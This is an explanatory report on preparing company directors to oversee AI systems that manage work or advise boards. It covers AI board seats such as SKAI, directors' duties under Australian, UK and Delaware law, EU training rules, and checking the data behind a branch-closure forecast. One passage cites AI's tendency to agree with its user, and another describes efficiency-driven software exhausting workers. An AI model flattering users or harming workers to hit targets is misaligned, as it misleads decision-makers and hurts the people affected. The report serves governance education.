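# Training company directors in AI ethics and data management to oversee algorithmic managers

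## What boards, algorithmic managers and AI recommendations are

Companies increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do work that human managers used to do, such as assigning shifts, rating staff, setting prices and proposing investments. The company's directors, who are the members of its board, stay legally responsible for the result, so there is interest in teaching them AI ethics and data management. AI ethics is the study and practice of deciding which goals, trade-offs and effects on people are acceptable in an AI system. Data management covers the practices that keep data accurate, traceable, lawful and suited to how a company uses it.

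### The board and the managers

A company's board answers for the company and oversees the managers who run it from day to day. The board approves the strategy, watches the large risks, judges how well the senior managers perform and decides the few matters too big to leave to them. Some directors are also managers. Those who are not are called non-executive directors, and they usually do the job part-time.

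Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, makes a good example because it publishes its board's workload in detail and has put an AI system on that board. The fund holds state assets in oil, uranium, railways, power and telecommunications, worth about $88 billion at the end of 2025 according to The Times of Central Asia's *Samruk-Kazyna*. Its board gives strategic guidance to a separate Management Board and controls its work, but generally may not take up matters reserved for management. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the annual report for 2025, the board held 21 meetings that year and considered 79 items. The directors met in person for five of those meetings and voted in absentia in the other sixteen. The fund sees the fall in items per meeting, from nine in 2019 to four in 2025, as a sign of deeper consideration, but that seems generous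 given how few of the meetings were in person. One of the independent directors is also chief executive of Masdar, the Abu Dhabi renewable energy company, and another sits on at least ten other boards.

People in that position cannot gather their own facts. They work from the board pack, the papers directors receive before a meeting, and managers supply most of its contents. *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026), an analysis from the International Bar Association, describes this as an instance of the agency problem, because the board depends on the executives it oversees for operating data and performance figures. Even honest managers influence what the board sees by choosing which figures to show and what to compare them with. Reporting schedules also delay information. Samruk-Kazyna's directors receive a consolidated report on critical risks every quarter, up to a month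 after the quarter ends, so a problem that begins in early January may not appear in that report until the end of April.

### Algorithmic managers

*Algorithmic Management* (Jarrahi, Möhlmann and Lee, 2023) defines the term as the delegation of managerial functions to algorithms in an organisation. In the familiar cases, algorithms direct, evaluate and discipline workers. Uber and Lyft direct drivers by matching them with passengers, and have automated nearly everything a traditional manager would do except handling some complaints and disputes. UPS uses sensors in its trucks to monitor drivers' movements and help evaluate them. Amazon uses algorithms to track workers' productivity, and the same software can generate dismissal paperwork for people who miss their targets. Salazar (2024), in *Directors’ Duties and the Collective Governance of Algorithmic Management Systems*, adds hiring to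 the list and describes such systems in companies of all sizes, where they manage full-time, part-time and remote staff as well as workers in the supply chain.

The term algorithmic manager also covers software that does managerial work other than managing workers, such as setting prices, dividing capital among projects or proposing strategy to executives. These systems differ in how much they decide without people. Microsoft's "productivity scores" showed managers how often their employees sent emails and joined video meetings. Jarrahi and colleagues point out that the scores measured only quantity, and a manager who knew the jobs had to work out what they meant. An AI-derived recommendation is a proposal or forecast that a system produces or largely shapes and that people then decide on. This includes a plan that a language model mostly wrote but an executive presents as his own.

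In 2023 Jarrahi and colleagues expected algorithms to take over narrow, repetitive decisions and, at the top of a company, to scan its surroundings for information, while people kept the loosely defined strategic decisions. AI has since moved into strategic work. Birchall (2026) reports in *Bots in the boardroom* that clients of Diligent, which makes software for boards, now ask for AI specialists, including a Middle East expert and a "futurist", to fill gaps in directors' knowledge. At one company that makes many acquisitions, a director has the AI argue against every deal.

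### Three places for the AI

What a director has to supervise depends on the AI's role. The AI can run an operation whose results the board sees, advise the board, or hold a seat on it.

Companies use AI mostly in operations. Bana and Julka cite data showing that over three-quarters of companies use it in at least one business area. At a delivery firm, for example, software might plan routes and score drivers. The board sees cost per parcel, staff turnover and perhaps a line about complaints, but never the routes or scores, and the software may have produced some of the figures it does see. Jarrahi and colleagues document the risk that systems built around efficiency will meet their targets by working people to exhaustion. If that happens to the drivers, cost per parcel improves first and the damage appears later in a different figure. Directors can catch this only if they know what to ask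 for, because the ordinary board pack may not show it.

Directors can at least see an AI that advises the board. The best-known early case is VITAL, a program that the Hong Kong venture capital firm Deep Knowledge Ventures appointed in 2014 to analyse biotechnology investments. Bana and Julka write that VITAL had voting rights on investment decisions. Aralova (2020), in *Appointing Artificial Intelligence as a Director of a Company*, writes that it was never formally a director, but that the human directors treated it as a board member "with observer status" and agreed to make no positive investment decision without its corroboration. Both accounts cite the same 2017 article in the Nikkei Asian Review. Aralova's is more specific and fits better with the rule, which Bana and Julka also describe, that directors in most jurisdictions must be natural persons. The agreement Aralova describes gave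 VITAL a veto over investments, even though it was formally only an observer.

International Holding Company of Abu Dhabi also chose non-voting observer status for the system it named Aiden Insight in 2024. Lloyds Banking Group has gone less far. In April 2026 it became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London stock market, to acknowledge using an AI agent for board work. Quinn's *Lloyds Trials AI "Boardroom Bot" in FTSE First* lists many duties for the agent, from summarising data to advising on cybersecurity and strengthening oversight of risk, with access to confidential material. Actual use looks narrower. Retail Banker International reported that Lloyds was mainly using the tool to help executives prepare for meetings, and quoted the bank's corporate governance director, Nicola Putland, as saying that it was "trialling" such tools. Bana and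 Julka still called it a pilot in August, and Birchall described much the same uses in November. Pippa Begg, who runs the supplier, Board Intelligence, can imagine a later version that interrupts a meeting to disagree. Although her company sells board AI, she calls a formal legal vote for an AI "a dangerous leap".

On 26 September 2025 the Kazakh government, the only shareholder of the sovereign wealth fund Samruk-Kazyna, elected an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the fund's board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) announced SKAI as a digital independent member with voting rights, and Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025) reported that its vote extends to strategic, financial and governance decisions. SKAI is based on Alem LLM, a Kazakh-language model, and runs in a closed system on a supercomputer in Kazakhstan.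 It analyses regulatory documents, the board's decisions since 2008 and other material the fund has accumulated.

SKAI draws largely on the fund's own archive, and people have to upload its meeting papers, so to that extent it depends on management just as a part-time human director does. This matters for the agency problem because Bana and Julka hope that AI will make boards less dependent on executives by letting directors analyse market intelligence and industry benchmarks themselves.

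The agenda for SKAI's first meeting covered the fund's results for nine months of 2025, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*. The fund's chief executive said SKAI "voted on all the items". By the end of the year, SKAI had taken part in six of the seven meetings held since its election.

SKAI's right to vote is disputed. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, quotes the Kazakh law on joint-stock companies, under which a board member "may only be a natural person". When an association of minority shareholders raised this point, the fund cited a special law under which its sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov argues persuasively that this provision settles who elects the directors but leaves open who is eligible. He also asks who signs SKAI's ballot when the board votes in absentia,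 since directors may not delegate their functions. The board met in person only five times in 2025 and SKAI took part in six meetings, so at least one of the six was a vote in absentia, for which a person presumably submitted SKAI's ballot.

Birchall reports that Kazakhstan's financial regulator has since said the appointment breaches national law. SKAI kept its seat. A 2026 draft listing document for the national railway, which the fund owns, describes SKAI as an additional board member "on a pilot basis" under the heading *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, from its sustainability report, lists SKAI as one of the board's eight members but not as one of the four independent ones, although the fund had introduced it as independent. The seat's future is now uncertain for reasons largely unrelated to AI. On 11 November 2026 the anti-corruption service detained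 the chief executive who had presented SKAI, on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. Kemelova (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, that the government had appointed his successor and that President Tokayev had criticised the fund's "ineffective boards of directors" and called for a package of reforms within a month.

A bot can influence a board's decisions without having a vote. VITAL had no vote but could block an investment, while SKAI has one vote among several and its role is legally disputed. The human directors cannot pass any of their responsibility to SKAI, because a bot "cannot be held personally responsible in law", as Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ told Birchall. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors at the search firm Odgers, knows of other boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, but calls the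 practice "very uncommon". Directors are far more likely to encounter AI in the company's operations or in their board papers.

### How far directors already use AI

In May 2026, the stock exchange operator Nasdaq published a survey of directors and executives about AI use on boards. *AI in the Boardroom*, a bulletin from the Canadian law firm Fasken, reports that 10% of respondents were using AI in connection with board work, 46% were exploring, testing or planning it, and 40% had no current plans. Only 8% said their board uses an approved AI tool, but Nasdaq adds that "by some accounts" about two-thirds of board members use AI in their role as directors.

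The two-thirds figure is less precise than the others, as its wording indicates. But even if the true share were half as large, most directors who use AI would be doing so without a board-approved tool. Lawyers call this "shadow AI". One danger is that a director pastes confidential papers into a public chatbot. Another, which bears more directly on oversight, is that a director reads an AI-derived recommendation that isn't labelled as one. The most common uses in the survey were drafting executive summaries (67%) and summarising documents or background material (65%), well ahead of taking notes at meetings (18%). Much of that is work on the board pack. A manager may use AI to write the summary of a proposal, and a director may use AI to shorten it further, without either knowing what the other did.

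Of the respondents, 79% named the accuracy and reliability of AI-generated content as a concern. They may still not check it carefully, because people who work with automated advice are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine without enough scrutiny. Bana and Julka cite a study by the software company SAP in which about 74% of executives reported more confidence in business advice from AI than in advice from colleagues or friends. The study covered executives rather than directors, and SAP sells AI products, so the figure is at most weak evidence about boards. In a Board Intelligence survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions humans should continue to make.

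Companies have found it easier to train their staff in AI than to say what a director should learn. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes* reports Samruk-Kazyna's own count of 239,000 employees across its group with training in basic AI skills. It is still unclear which competences a director needs to supervise an algorithmic manager or weigh an AI-derived recommendation, and what training can teach them to someone who does the job part-time and may have no technical background. It is also unclear whether such training improves a board's oversight or mainly makes directors feel better informed. Researchers have seldom tested AI training on directors. Most of the experimental evidence comes from other people who work with AI advice, and it may not carry over to a boardroom.

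## What the law expects directors to understand

Directors' duty to act with reasonable care, skill and diligence covers an algorithmic manager just as it covers the rest of the company's business. The duty seldom specifies what a director must know about a technology. Courts usually decide that after something has gone wrong and the directors say they relied on other people. Australian law illustrates this defence well because its Corporations Act lists the conditions for relying on others. The defence failed in a large case about a property group's accounts, but succeeded for some of the defendants in a case about a casino operator. Newer rules, most of them European, go further by requiring training.

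### Delegating and relying

Under section 180(1) of the Act, directors and officers must show the care and diligence that a reasonable person would show in the same office, with the same responsibilities, in a company in the same circumstances. Inexperience does not lower the standard. Middleton (2011), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey*, cited a case in which the court refused to make allowances for a director who had left school at fourteen and spent most of his life as a market gardener. However, a mistake does not by itself breach the duty.

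In *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Bell (2026), the Chief Justice of New South Wales, examines what the Act's provisions on delegation mean for AI. Section 198D allows directors to delegate their powers to a committee, a fellow director, an employee or "any other person". An AI system is not a person, so a board cannot delegate to it. The board can delegate to a manager who then uses AI, but under section 190 the directors remain responsible for what the manager does, as if they had done it themselves. The exception is if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the manager would respect the duties of directors and the company's constitution, and that the manager was reliable and competent for the task. They must believe in the manager's reliability and competence in good faith, and after proper inquiry if the circumstances called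 for one.

Bell asks whether "competent", when the manager has used AI, means competent at the task, at using AI, or both. He leaves the question open, but adds that a director would have to justify trusting such a manager given what everyone now knows about AI's errors, biases and tendency to agree with its user.

Section 189 separately covers directors' reliance on information or advice. A court presumes that the reliance was reasonable if the director acted in good faith, assessed the information independently, and got it from a suitable source. Suitable sources are an employee or professional adviser whom the director reasonably believed competent, another director or officer acting within their authority, or a committee on which the director did not sit. An opponent can still prove that the reliance was unreasonable.

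An AI-derived recommendation fits this scheme badly. Every source on the list is a person or a group of people, so a director who takes an answer straight from a chatbot gets no presumption. If an employee passes the answer on, the director may need grounds to think that the employee uses AI responsibly. Bell also asks how anyone can independently assess advice without knowing the data or reasoning behind it. This difficulty is real but may be smaller than it looks. Few directors can reconstruct an actuary's calculation, but they can ask how accurate earlier forecasts were and who has checked the method. They can ask the same questions about an AI system, though Bell does not say whether that would be enough.

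In *ASIC v Bekier*, the casino case, the judge held that directors may rely on management without verification unless they know of facts that rule out reliance, or would know of them if they took ordinary care. JWS (2026), an Australian law firm, also quotes him as saying that directors may expect managers to report operational problems unless there is reason to think management "not honest, trustworthy or competent". A director must inquire once something has aroused their suspicion, or would have aroused a prudent director's.

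Bell recounts a Delaware case of this kind. The chief executive of the games publisher Krafton wanted to avoid paying up to $250 million to the sellers of a studio the company had bought. Krafton's lawyers warned him that dismissing the studio's key staff would not end the obligation and could bring a lawsuit. He turned to ChatGPT, followed almost all of its recommendations and lost in court. The dispute was about a contract, so it settled nothing about directors' duties. But it would be hard to call his reliance on the chatbot reasonable after competent people had advised the opposite.

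Australian directors have one more defence, the business judgment rule in section 180(2). It protects a decision if the director makes it in good faith, has no personal interest in it, is informed about it to the extent they reasonably believe appropriate, and rationally believes it serves the company. The rational belief must be the director's own and rest on some reasoning, even if the reasoning is unconvincing. Bell thinks it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts a bot's recommendation could use this defence.

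### Centro: accounts the directors had to read themselves

The Centro group owned shopping centres. Its annual reports for the year to 30 June 2007 classed as long-term about A$1.5 billion of one listed entity's short-term debts and about A$500 million of another's. They also left out guarantees of about US$1.75 billion that the group had given for an associated company after the balance date. Anyone reading the reports would have underestimated how much money Centro had to find within a year. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the companies regulator, sued the chief executive, six non-executive directors and the chief financial officer.

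The directors had a strong case for relying on others. Their qualified finance chief and PwC, a large audit firm, had both told them that the accounts were in order, and neither had mentioned an error in the preliminary figures that came to light before the final accounts. Centro's own accounting manual misstated the relevant rule. One of the papers that ASIC relied on took up two pages of a board pack of more than 1,180. An experienced auditor testified for the directors that it would be "rare indeed" for a non-executive to notice a breach of accounting policy. Middleton accepted most of this and called the directors intelligent and conscientious, but found that they had all breached the duty of care.

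He reasoned that because the Act requires the directors themselves to approve the financial statements and declare that they give a true and fair view, each director has to read and understand them, even if managers draft them and auditors check them. Each director has to compare the statements with what he already knows about the company, or should know, and ask about anything that doesn't fit.

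At Centro the comparison was not difficult. Under a note in the accounts, borrowings counted as current unless the group had an unconditional right to put off repayment for at least twelve months. The directors' own expert agreed that the note's plain meaning was clear. The directors had also received regular papers about the group's loans. On 6 September 2007, the day they approved the accounts, they approved extending one bank facility from the end of that month to 31 March 2008, still less than twelve months after the balance date. Middleton gave little weight to the size of the board pack. "A board can control the information it receives," he wrote, and if there was a lot to read, the directors should have taken more time. He accepted that volume might excuse a lapse over less significant documents.

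The case is narrower than its reputation suggests. Middleton said that it did not concern a need to verify information or scrutinise data outside each director's own knowledge. ASIC argued that the directors were plainly financially literate but had failed to concentrate. Middleton also declined to decide whether directors in general must know accounting practice and standards. It was enough that the directors should know the basic elements of the one or two standards that mattered on the face of these accounts.

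### Star: risks that never reached the board

Star Entertainment ran casinos in New South Wales and Queensland. Suncity, which had an exclusive gaming room at the Sydney casino, was its largest "junket", a business that brings in high-stakes gamblers. ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026) puts Star's turnover from Suncity at about A$5.9 billion in the 2019 financial year. The accounting firm KPMG had reported deficiencies in Star's controls against money laundering, and there were concerns about how Suncity's people behaved in the gaming room. Star's customers also obtained more than A$900 million with China UnionPay cards at National Australia Bank machines on its premises between 2013 and 2019. UnionPay prohibited gambling with its cards, and Star misled the bank about how customers were using them.

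ASIC sued eleven directors and executives. Two executives admitted breaches before the trial. In March 2026 Justice Michael Lee found that the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the general counsel, Paula Martin, had breached their duty of care. He dismissed the case against all seven non-executive directors.

The documents showed that Bekier had critical information about serious risks and neither acted on it nor told the board. He argued that subordinates had repeatedly assured him that the controls worked. According to Furness, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*, the court found that he had not independently assessed what they told him. The business judgment rule did not protect him, because nobody had put a decision to the board and the minutes recorded none. Martin argued that she mostly attended board meetings to take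 the minutes, that the chief executive decided what went before the directors, and that other people knew what she knew. But her own evidence was that she was the officer responsible for raising legal and compliance risks with the board. The court held that she had to inform and advise the board even where she had no power to decide. According to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026), in June the judge disqualified Bekier from managing corporations for six years, with a penalty of A$700,000, and Martin for seven years, with a penalty of A$400,000.

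The non-executive directors won because they had not been in a position to know about serious risks. They were entitled to expect the chief executive and general counsel to bring such risks to them, and neither did. Some of the relevant facts were in the board packs, but in appendices or in a toned-down form in the chief executive's reports. ASIC had to prove that a reasonable director with the same knowledge would have taken the steps it listed, and it could not. Corrs' *Governance accountability after ASIC v Bekier & Ors* explains that ASIC's arguments were also in tension, because it said both that executives had kept the board uninformed and that the board should have seen that the information it was getting was inadequate. The non-executive directors did not give evidence, so the court had to work largely from minutes and emails.

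Seah and Marazita, in *ASIC v Bekier (Liability Judgment)*, take from the case that "passive oversight is not enough". The judge certainly wanted boards to draw that lesson. In his later ruling, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)*, Lee (2026) wrote that he had not endorsed how the board had worked by clearing the non-executives, and that nearly all of the directors had failed to pursue inquiries with the rigour one might expect. Yet the non-executives won despite being fairly passive, and ASIC has said that it will not appeal. Lee attributes the result partly to the way ASIC pleaded its case, so a better-framed claim might succeed against a similar board.

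The two cases suggest how a court might treat a board that failed to supervise an algorithmic manager. In the earlier example, a delivery firm's software exhausts its drivers. If managers keep the drivers' complaints to themselves and the board pack shows only a falling cost per parcel, the directors are in much the same position as Star's. If the pack also shows that staff turnover has doubled since the software arrived, that should prompt them to ask questions, and the Centro case is the closer comparison. The business judgment rule would probably be of little use to them in either situation. Corrs notes that it protects conscious decisions but not continuing monitoring, which is most of what supervising such a system involves.

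### What the judge said about board packs and AI

In the Star case, the non-executive directors said that important details were buried in their board packs. *AI and board reporting*, an article from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), quotes Lee's complaint that a once modest bundle of papers has become "an electronic publishing project", with layers of summaries and annexures. Directors respond by reading what looks central, scanning the rest and assuming that someone would have highlighted anything alarming. Lee thought managers had a motive to include everything, because a a complete pack protects them from criticism. He blamed managers for failing to condense the material and the board for failing to control it. At least once, Star's directors also received important papers only moments before the day's meetings began.

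AI summaries are an obvious remedy, and Lee accepted that many directors already use them informally. He thought "principled and transparent" use of new technology could relieve part of the overload. He said it was prudent for boards to adopt formal policies on AI and not to tolerate unofficial use. In his view, technology might help a director understand the papers but could not replace informed human judgement. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes the judgment as the first in Australia to deal with the use of AI in a board setting.

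None of the remarks on AI was needed for the result. Nobody alleged that a Star director had used AI, and the events took place before ChatGPT existed. The court's summary of the issues, reproduced in Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment)* (2026), lists the effect of AI on corporate governance only as a "consideration", and the law firm Maddocks refers to "general comments and observations". Such remarks, known as obiter dicta, do not bind later courts but may persuade them. Bell has endorsed Lee's view that boards should control and disclose their use of AI, but he did so in a lecture, which is not binding either. No Australian court has yet had to decide whether a director who read only an AI summary of a paper has read the paper. On Middleton's reasoning, a director who read only an AI summary of the annual accounts would probably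 breach their duty, because it requires them to read the statements themselves.

### Britain and Delaware

Section 174 of the UK Companies Act 2006 measures a director against a reasonably diligent person who has both the general knowledge, skill and experience reasonably expected of someone doing the director's job and any that the director actually has. The expectations of the job set a minimum, and a director's own expertise can only raise it, so a former data scientist on a board has to meet a higher standard than her colleagues when the board discusses a model. Training a director in AI may therefore increase what the law expects of that director.

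The English case closest to the supervision of an algorithm arose from the collapse of Barings, a London bank, in 1995. Its trader Nick Leeson had lost more than the bank's capital on derivatives in Singapore, while senior people in London accepted his reported profits without understanding how he could be making them. In the disqualification proceedings that followed, the High Court held that directors have a continuing duty to acquire and maintain enough knowledge of the business to do their job, and that they must still supervise the functions they delegate. A director who receives excellent results from a pricing system and cannot explain them is in a similar position to the senior people at Barings. Enforcement is less direct than in Australia. Directors owe the duty to the company, so the company, or a liquidator or shareholder on its behalf, usually has to sue, although a court can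 also disqualify an unfit director.

Delaware law, which governs many large American companies because they are incorporated there, requires much less. In a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark, the state's Court of Chancery held that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that informs them about legal compliance. Delaware's Supreme Court later held that directors are liable only if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system or consciously failed to monitor the one they had. Both amount to bad faith, which is hard to prove. A director who sincerely tries to oversee an algorithm but understands nothing about it does not breach this duty. Delaware also allows companies to exempt directors from damages for mere carelessness.

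Courts sometimes allow Caremark claims to proceed. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed one against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because the complaint alleged that the board had no committee or regular process for overseeing food safety. By analogy, a company whose main business runs on an algorithm should have a regular way to report the algorithm's failures to the board. Caremark gives directors a reason to set up that reporting but very little reason to learn how to evaluate the reports.

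### Rules that require competence or training

Some laws and listing rules now require board members to be trained or to keep their knowledge up to date. Article 5(4) of DORA, the EU regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms, requires members of a firm's management body to keep their knowledge of technology risk up to date. Article 20(2) of NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity, requires training for the management bodies of organisations in important sectors such as energy, transport and health. The Hong Kong stock exchange has required training for all directors of listed companies since July 2025.

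Three other European provisions concern the people who work with AI. Article 4 of the AI Act covers AI literacy, which means knowing enough about AI systems, including their limits, to use or supervise them. Article 26(2) covers the people who oversee "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for hiring, allocating tasks and evaluating workers. Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive covers human oversight at companies such as ride-hailing and delivery platforms.

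| Rule | Who must be competent or trained | In what | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, Article 5(4) | Members of the management body | Enough to understand and assess technology risk and its effect on the firm, through regular training in proportion to the risk | National financial supervisors; the European Central Bank for the largest banks |
| NIS2, Article 20(2) | Members of management bodies; states encourage similar training for staff | Identifying risks and assessing how the organisation manages cybersecurity | National cybersecurity authorities |
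| AI Act, Article 4 (2024 wording) | Staff and others who operate or use AI for the company | A sufficient level of AI literacy for their background and the system's use | National market surveillance authorities |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | The people a company assigns to oversee a high-risk system | The competence and training necessary for oversight, with authority and support | National market surveillance authorities |
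| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | The people who oversee and evaluate automated decisions | The competence and training necessary for that work, with authority to override | National data-protection and labour authorities |
| Hong Kong listing rules | All directors of listed companies; 24 hours within 18 months for most first-time directors | Board duties, law, governance, risk management and developments in the industry | The stock exchange |

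The Digital Omnibus, an EU amending law in force since 27 July 2026, has delayed part of this. The duties for high-risk systems, including Article 26(2), now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as managing workers and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Article 4, which covers companies' duty on AI literacy, had applied since February 2025. In its proposal for the Omnibus, the European Commission sought to replace that duty with one requiring the Commission and member states to encourage AI literacy, so the 2024 wording is not a safe guide to what companies must do now. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law.

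None of the six rules requires directors, as directors, to learn about AI. DORA comes closest, because a bank's AI systems are part of its technology and their failure is a technology risk. But a director could satisfy Article 5(4) with a thorough course on outages, suppliers and cyberattacks that never covers whether a lending model treats applicants fairly. The Hong Kong training topics could include AI but don't have to, and experienced directors there have no minimum number of training hours. The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive do address algorithmic managers, but their training requirements usually apply to people several levels below the board. A director's part is to make sure the company has appointed such people. Article 10 of the directive is a particularly useful model because it also protects them from dismissal or other punishment for doing the job.

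### What supervisors said in 2026

Financial supervisors can press boards on AI without a new statute, as the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) has begun to do. In late 2025 it looked at how a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees were using AI. APRA (2026) reported in a letter to the industry on 30 April that boards were keen on the benefits, but that many were "still developing the technical literacy required to provide effective challenge". They relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries, without examining risks such as unpredictable model behaviour. APRA now expects boards, at a minimum, to understand AI well enough to set strategic direction and challenge management, and to oversee an AI strategy with defined triggers for action when a system does not work as expected. It says it will take stronger action, including enforcement where appropriate,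 against firms that fail to manage AI risks adequately.

The letter provides evidence about actual boards, which is scarce, but APRA does not say how many firms it examined or how it judged literacy. APRA also found that many internal audit and risk teams lack the skills and tools to assess AI. The law allows a director to rely on an employee only if she reasonably believes the employee is competent. After such a public warning from the regulator, a bank director should probably ask what internal auditors know about AI before accepting their approval of an AI system.

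ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, told directors in March 2026 that every board needs to discuss its use of AI and decide on its policies and appetite for risk. Bell quotes the speech and also cites ASIC's earlier guidance that directors should know how much they themselves rely on AI-generated information.

### Is financial literacy a precedent?

People who want directors to learn about AI often compare it to accounting. They argue that directors once left the accounts to the accountants, but courts came to require every director to understand the basics. AI now matters as much to many companies as debt did to Centro, they say, so courts should come to require AI literacy too. Bell sketches a version of this argument. If AI has become critical to a company's operations, its use may be an important matter that falls specifically within the board's responsibilities, and close knowledge of it may be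 part of the minimum the law requires of every director.

The comparison with financial literacy holds in some respects. Middleton expected every director, regardless of background, to know only a little accounting, essentially that a debt due within a year is a current liability. Some ideas about AI are about as difficult, for example that a model can lose accuracy when the world changes, or that testing a model on the data used to build it proves little. Middleton also wrote that directors must pay attention to matters that ought to attract inquiry, even outside their own expertise.

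The comparison between accounts and algorithms is weaker on the point that decided the Centro case. The Act requires directors to approve the accounts personally, which is why they could not leave the reading to others, but it does not require them to approve an algorithm. Accounts also come in a standard form, with published definitions and an independent auditor's opinion, so directors everywhere can learn to read the same few documents. Scheduling and pricing systems have no equivalent set of statements. And the Centro directors already had the facts that contradicted the accounts, whereas a director looking at an AI-derived recommendation may have nothing to compare it with. The case supports a modest duty to know the basic concepts and to speak up when a recommendation conflicts with what the director knows about the business. It offers much less support for a duty to study how AI works,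 particularly because Middleton left open how much accounting directors must know.

ASIC went further in that case, arguing that a director who missed the errors because he lacked financial literacy had breached his duty by failing to acquire it. If the same argument applied to AI, the duty of care would require directors to get training. But nobody claimed that the Centro directors were financially illiterate, so the court did not need to rule on the argument.

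The opposite complaint is that a general duty is too vague to make anyone learn a technical skill. Bell's lecture provides some unintended evidence for this. He asks whether a director with only rudimentary knowledge of AI lacks due diligence, and how much a board must invest in making its members AI-literate, but largely declines to answer because such questions may come before him as a judge. A director is unlikely to work out from the statute how much to learn when the Chief Justice of New South Wales cannot say. The Star case also supports the complaint, because a duty that depends heavily on what directors knew gives them a weak incentive to find out more.

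Bell nevertheless sees merit in general principles, drawing on the legal scholars Julia Black and Vivienne Brand, who argue that broad duties adapt to new problems better than detailed rules. This seems right for a technology that changes so fast. A rule written in 2022 about what directors must know of AI would have barely covered chatbots. The Australian government has likewise moved from planning specific "guardrails" on AI to relying mainly on existing, technology-neutral law.

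The specific training rules are not much more precise than the duty of care. DORA and NIS2 both require "sufficient" knowledge, and neither sets an examination. Their main advantage is that a supervisor can ask a board what it has learned before anything goes wrong. APRA wrote to the boards it supervises within months of examining how their firms used AI, whereas Star's directors learned only in March 2026 whether their oversight in 2018 and 2019 had been good enough.

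## Checking the data behind a recommendation

Before an AI-derived recommendation reaches the board pack, people or software have collected records, cleaned them, chosen what to predict, built a model, tested it, put it to use and summarised the result. A mistake at any step can make the recommendation wrong, and directors usually see only the summary. They cannot redo the work, but they can ask about each step and learn to tell a good answer from a poor one.

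### A proposal to close 30 branches

In a hypothetical example, a bank's planning system recommends closing 30 branches that bring in €60 million a year. Closing them would save €15 million a year in costs. The system forecasts that the bank would keep 95% of the income, because most customers would move to another branch or to the bank's app. By that forecast, the bank would lose €3 million of income and gain €12 million a year overall.

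Before asking about the data, a director can work out how wrong the 95% would have to be to change the decision. If the bank keeps a share *r* of the income, its yearly gain in millions of euros is

15 − 60 × (1 − *r*)

The bank gains €12 million at 95%, gains €3 million at 80%, and breaks even at 75%, so each percentage point is worth €600,000. The savings are mostly rent and wages, which the bank knows well, so the case for closing depends almost entirely on whether the 95% figure is accurate.

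That figure comes from 40 branches that the bank closed after a merger. All 40 had another of the bank's branches nearby, but most of the 30 on the new list do not. The board pack leaves out this difference.

### From raw records to the board pack

The records behind a recommendation may be incomplete, out of date or wrong. *AI and Board Governance* (2023), from the US National Association of Corporate Directors, warns that AI systems are only as trustworthy as the data they learn from and work with. A company also has to be allowed to use the data. Under EU law it needs a lawful basis for using personal data, such as consent or a contract, and generally cannot reuse the data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. If the bank collected the locations of card payments to detect fraud, someone should check whether it may use them to predict which branch a customer will visit next.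 KPMG's *AI Governance Principles for Boards* (2026), written with the business school INSEAD, says boards should oversee whether management has obtained data legally and has permission to use it as it does.

Analysts then clean the data by removing duplicates, filling gaps and dropping records they cannot use. Each choice may be sensible and still change the answer. Suppose the bank's analysts dropped customers with less than a full year of records after a closure. They would have removed many of those who left because of the closure, and the share of income the bank kept would look too high. Data lineage, the record of where data came from and what was done to them, lets others find such a choice.

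The choice of what to predict gets too little attention. The bank wants to know how much income it will keep in the long run, but its system predicts income twelve months after a closure, because the records contain that figure. A customer with a five-year mortgage will still be paying after twelve months even if she has already decided to take her next mortgage elsewhere. No technical test will find this problem, because the system may predict the twelve-month figure perfectly. Directors who know the business are well placed to notice the problem.

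The model may pick up chance patterns, especially when it is built on as few as 40 past closures. If it forecasts no better than the plain average of past closures, its complexity adds nothing and may hide an assumption.

Validation means testing the model on cases that were not used to build it. A good result shows that the model works on cases like those in the test, which may differ from those the board is considering. Directors should ask for the range of errors as well as the average, since a model that is right on average can be badly wrong about individual branches, or wrong more often about some groups of people than others.

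Once the model is in use, it can lose accuracy as the world changes, which is called drift. If a rival launches a good banking app, customers may leave more readily than they did after the merger. The bank will notice only if somebody compares forecasts with results. The things KPMG expects companies to monitor include "output drift", testing and the handling of incidents.

Finally, a manager or a language model shortens the analysis to a page or a paragraph. "95%, for branches with another branch nearby" becomes "95%, based on past closures", which is true but omits the most important condition.

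| Step | Question for management | What a satisfactory answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Where did the records come from, and may we use them for this? | A lineage record with sources and dates; the lawful basis for any personal data |
| Cleaning | What did you leave out or fill in? | The number of records affected, the reasons, and the result with and without the changes |
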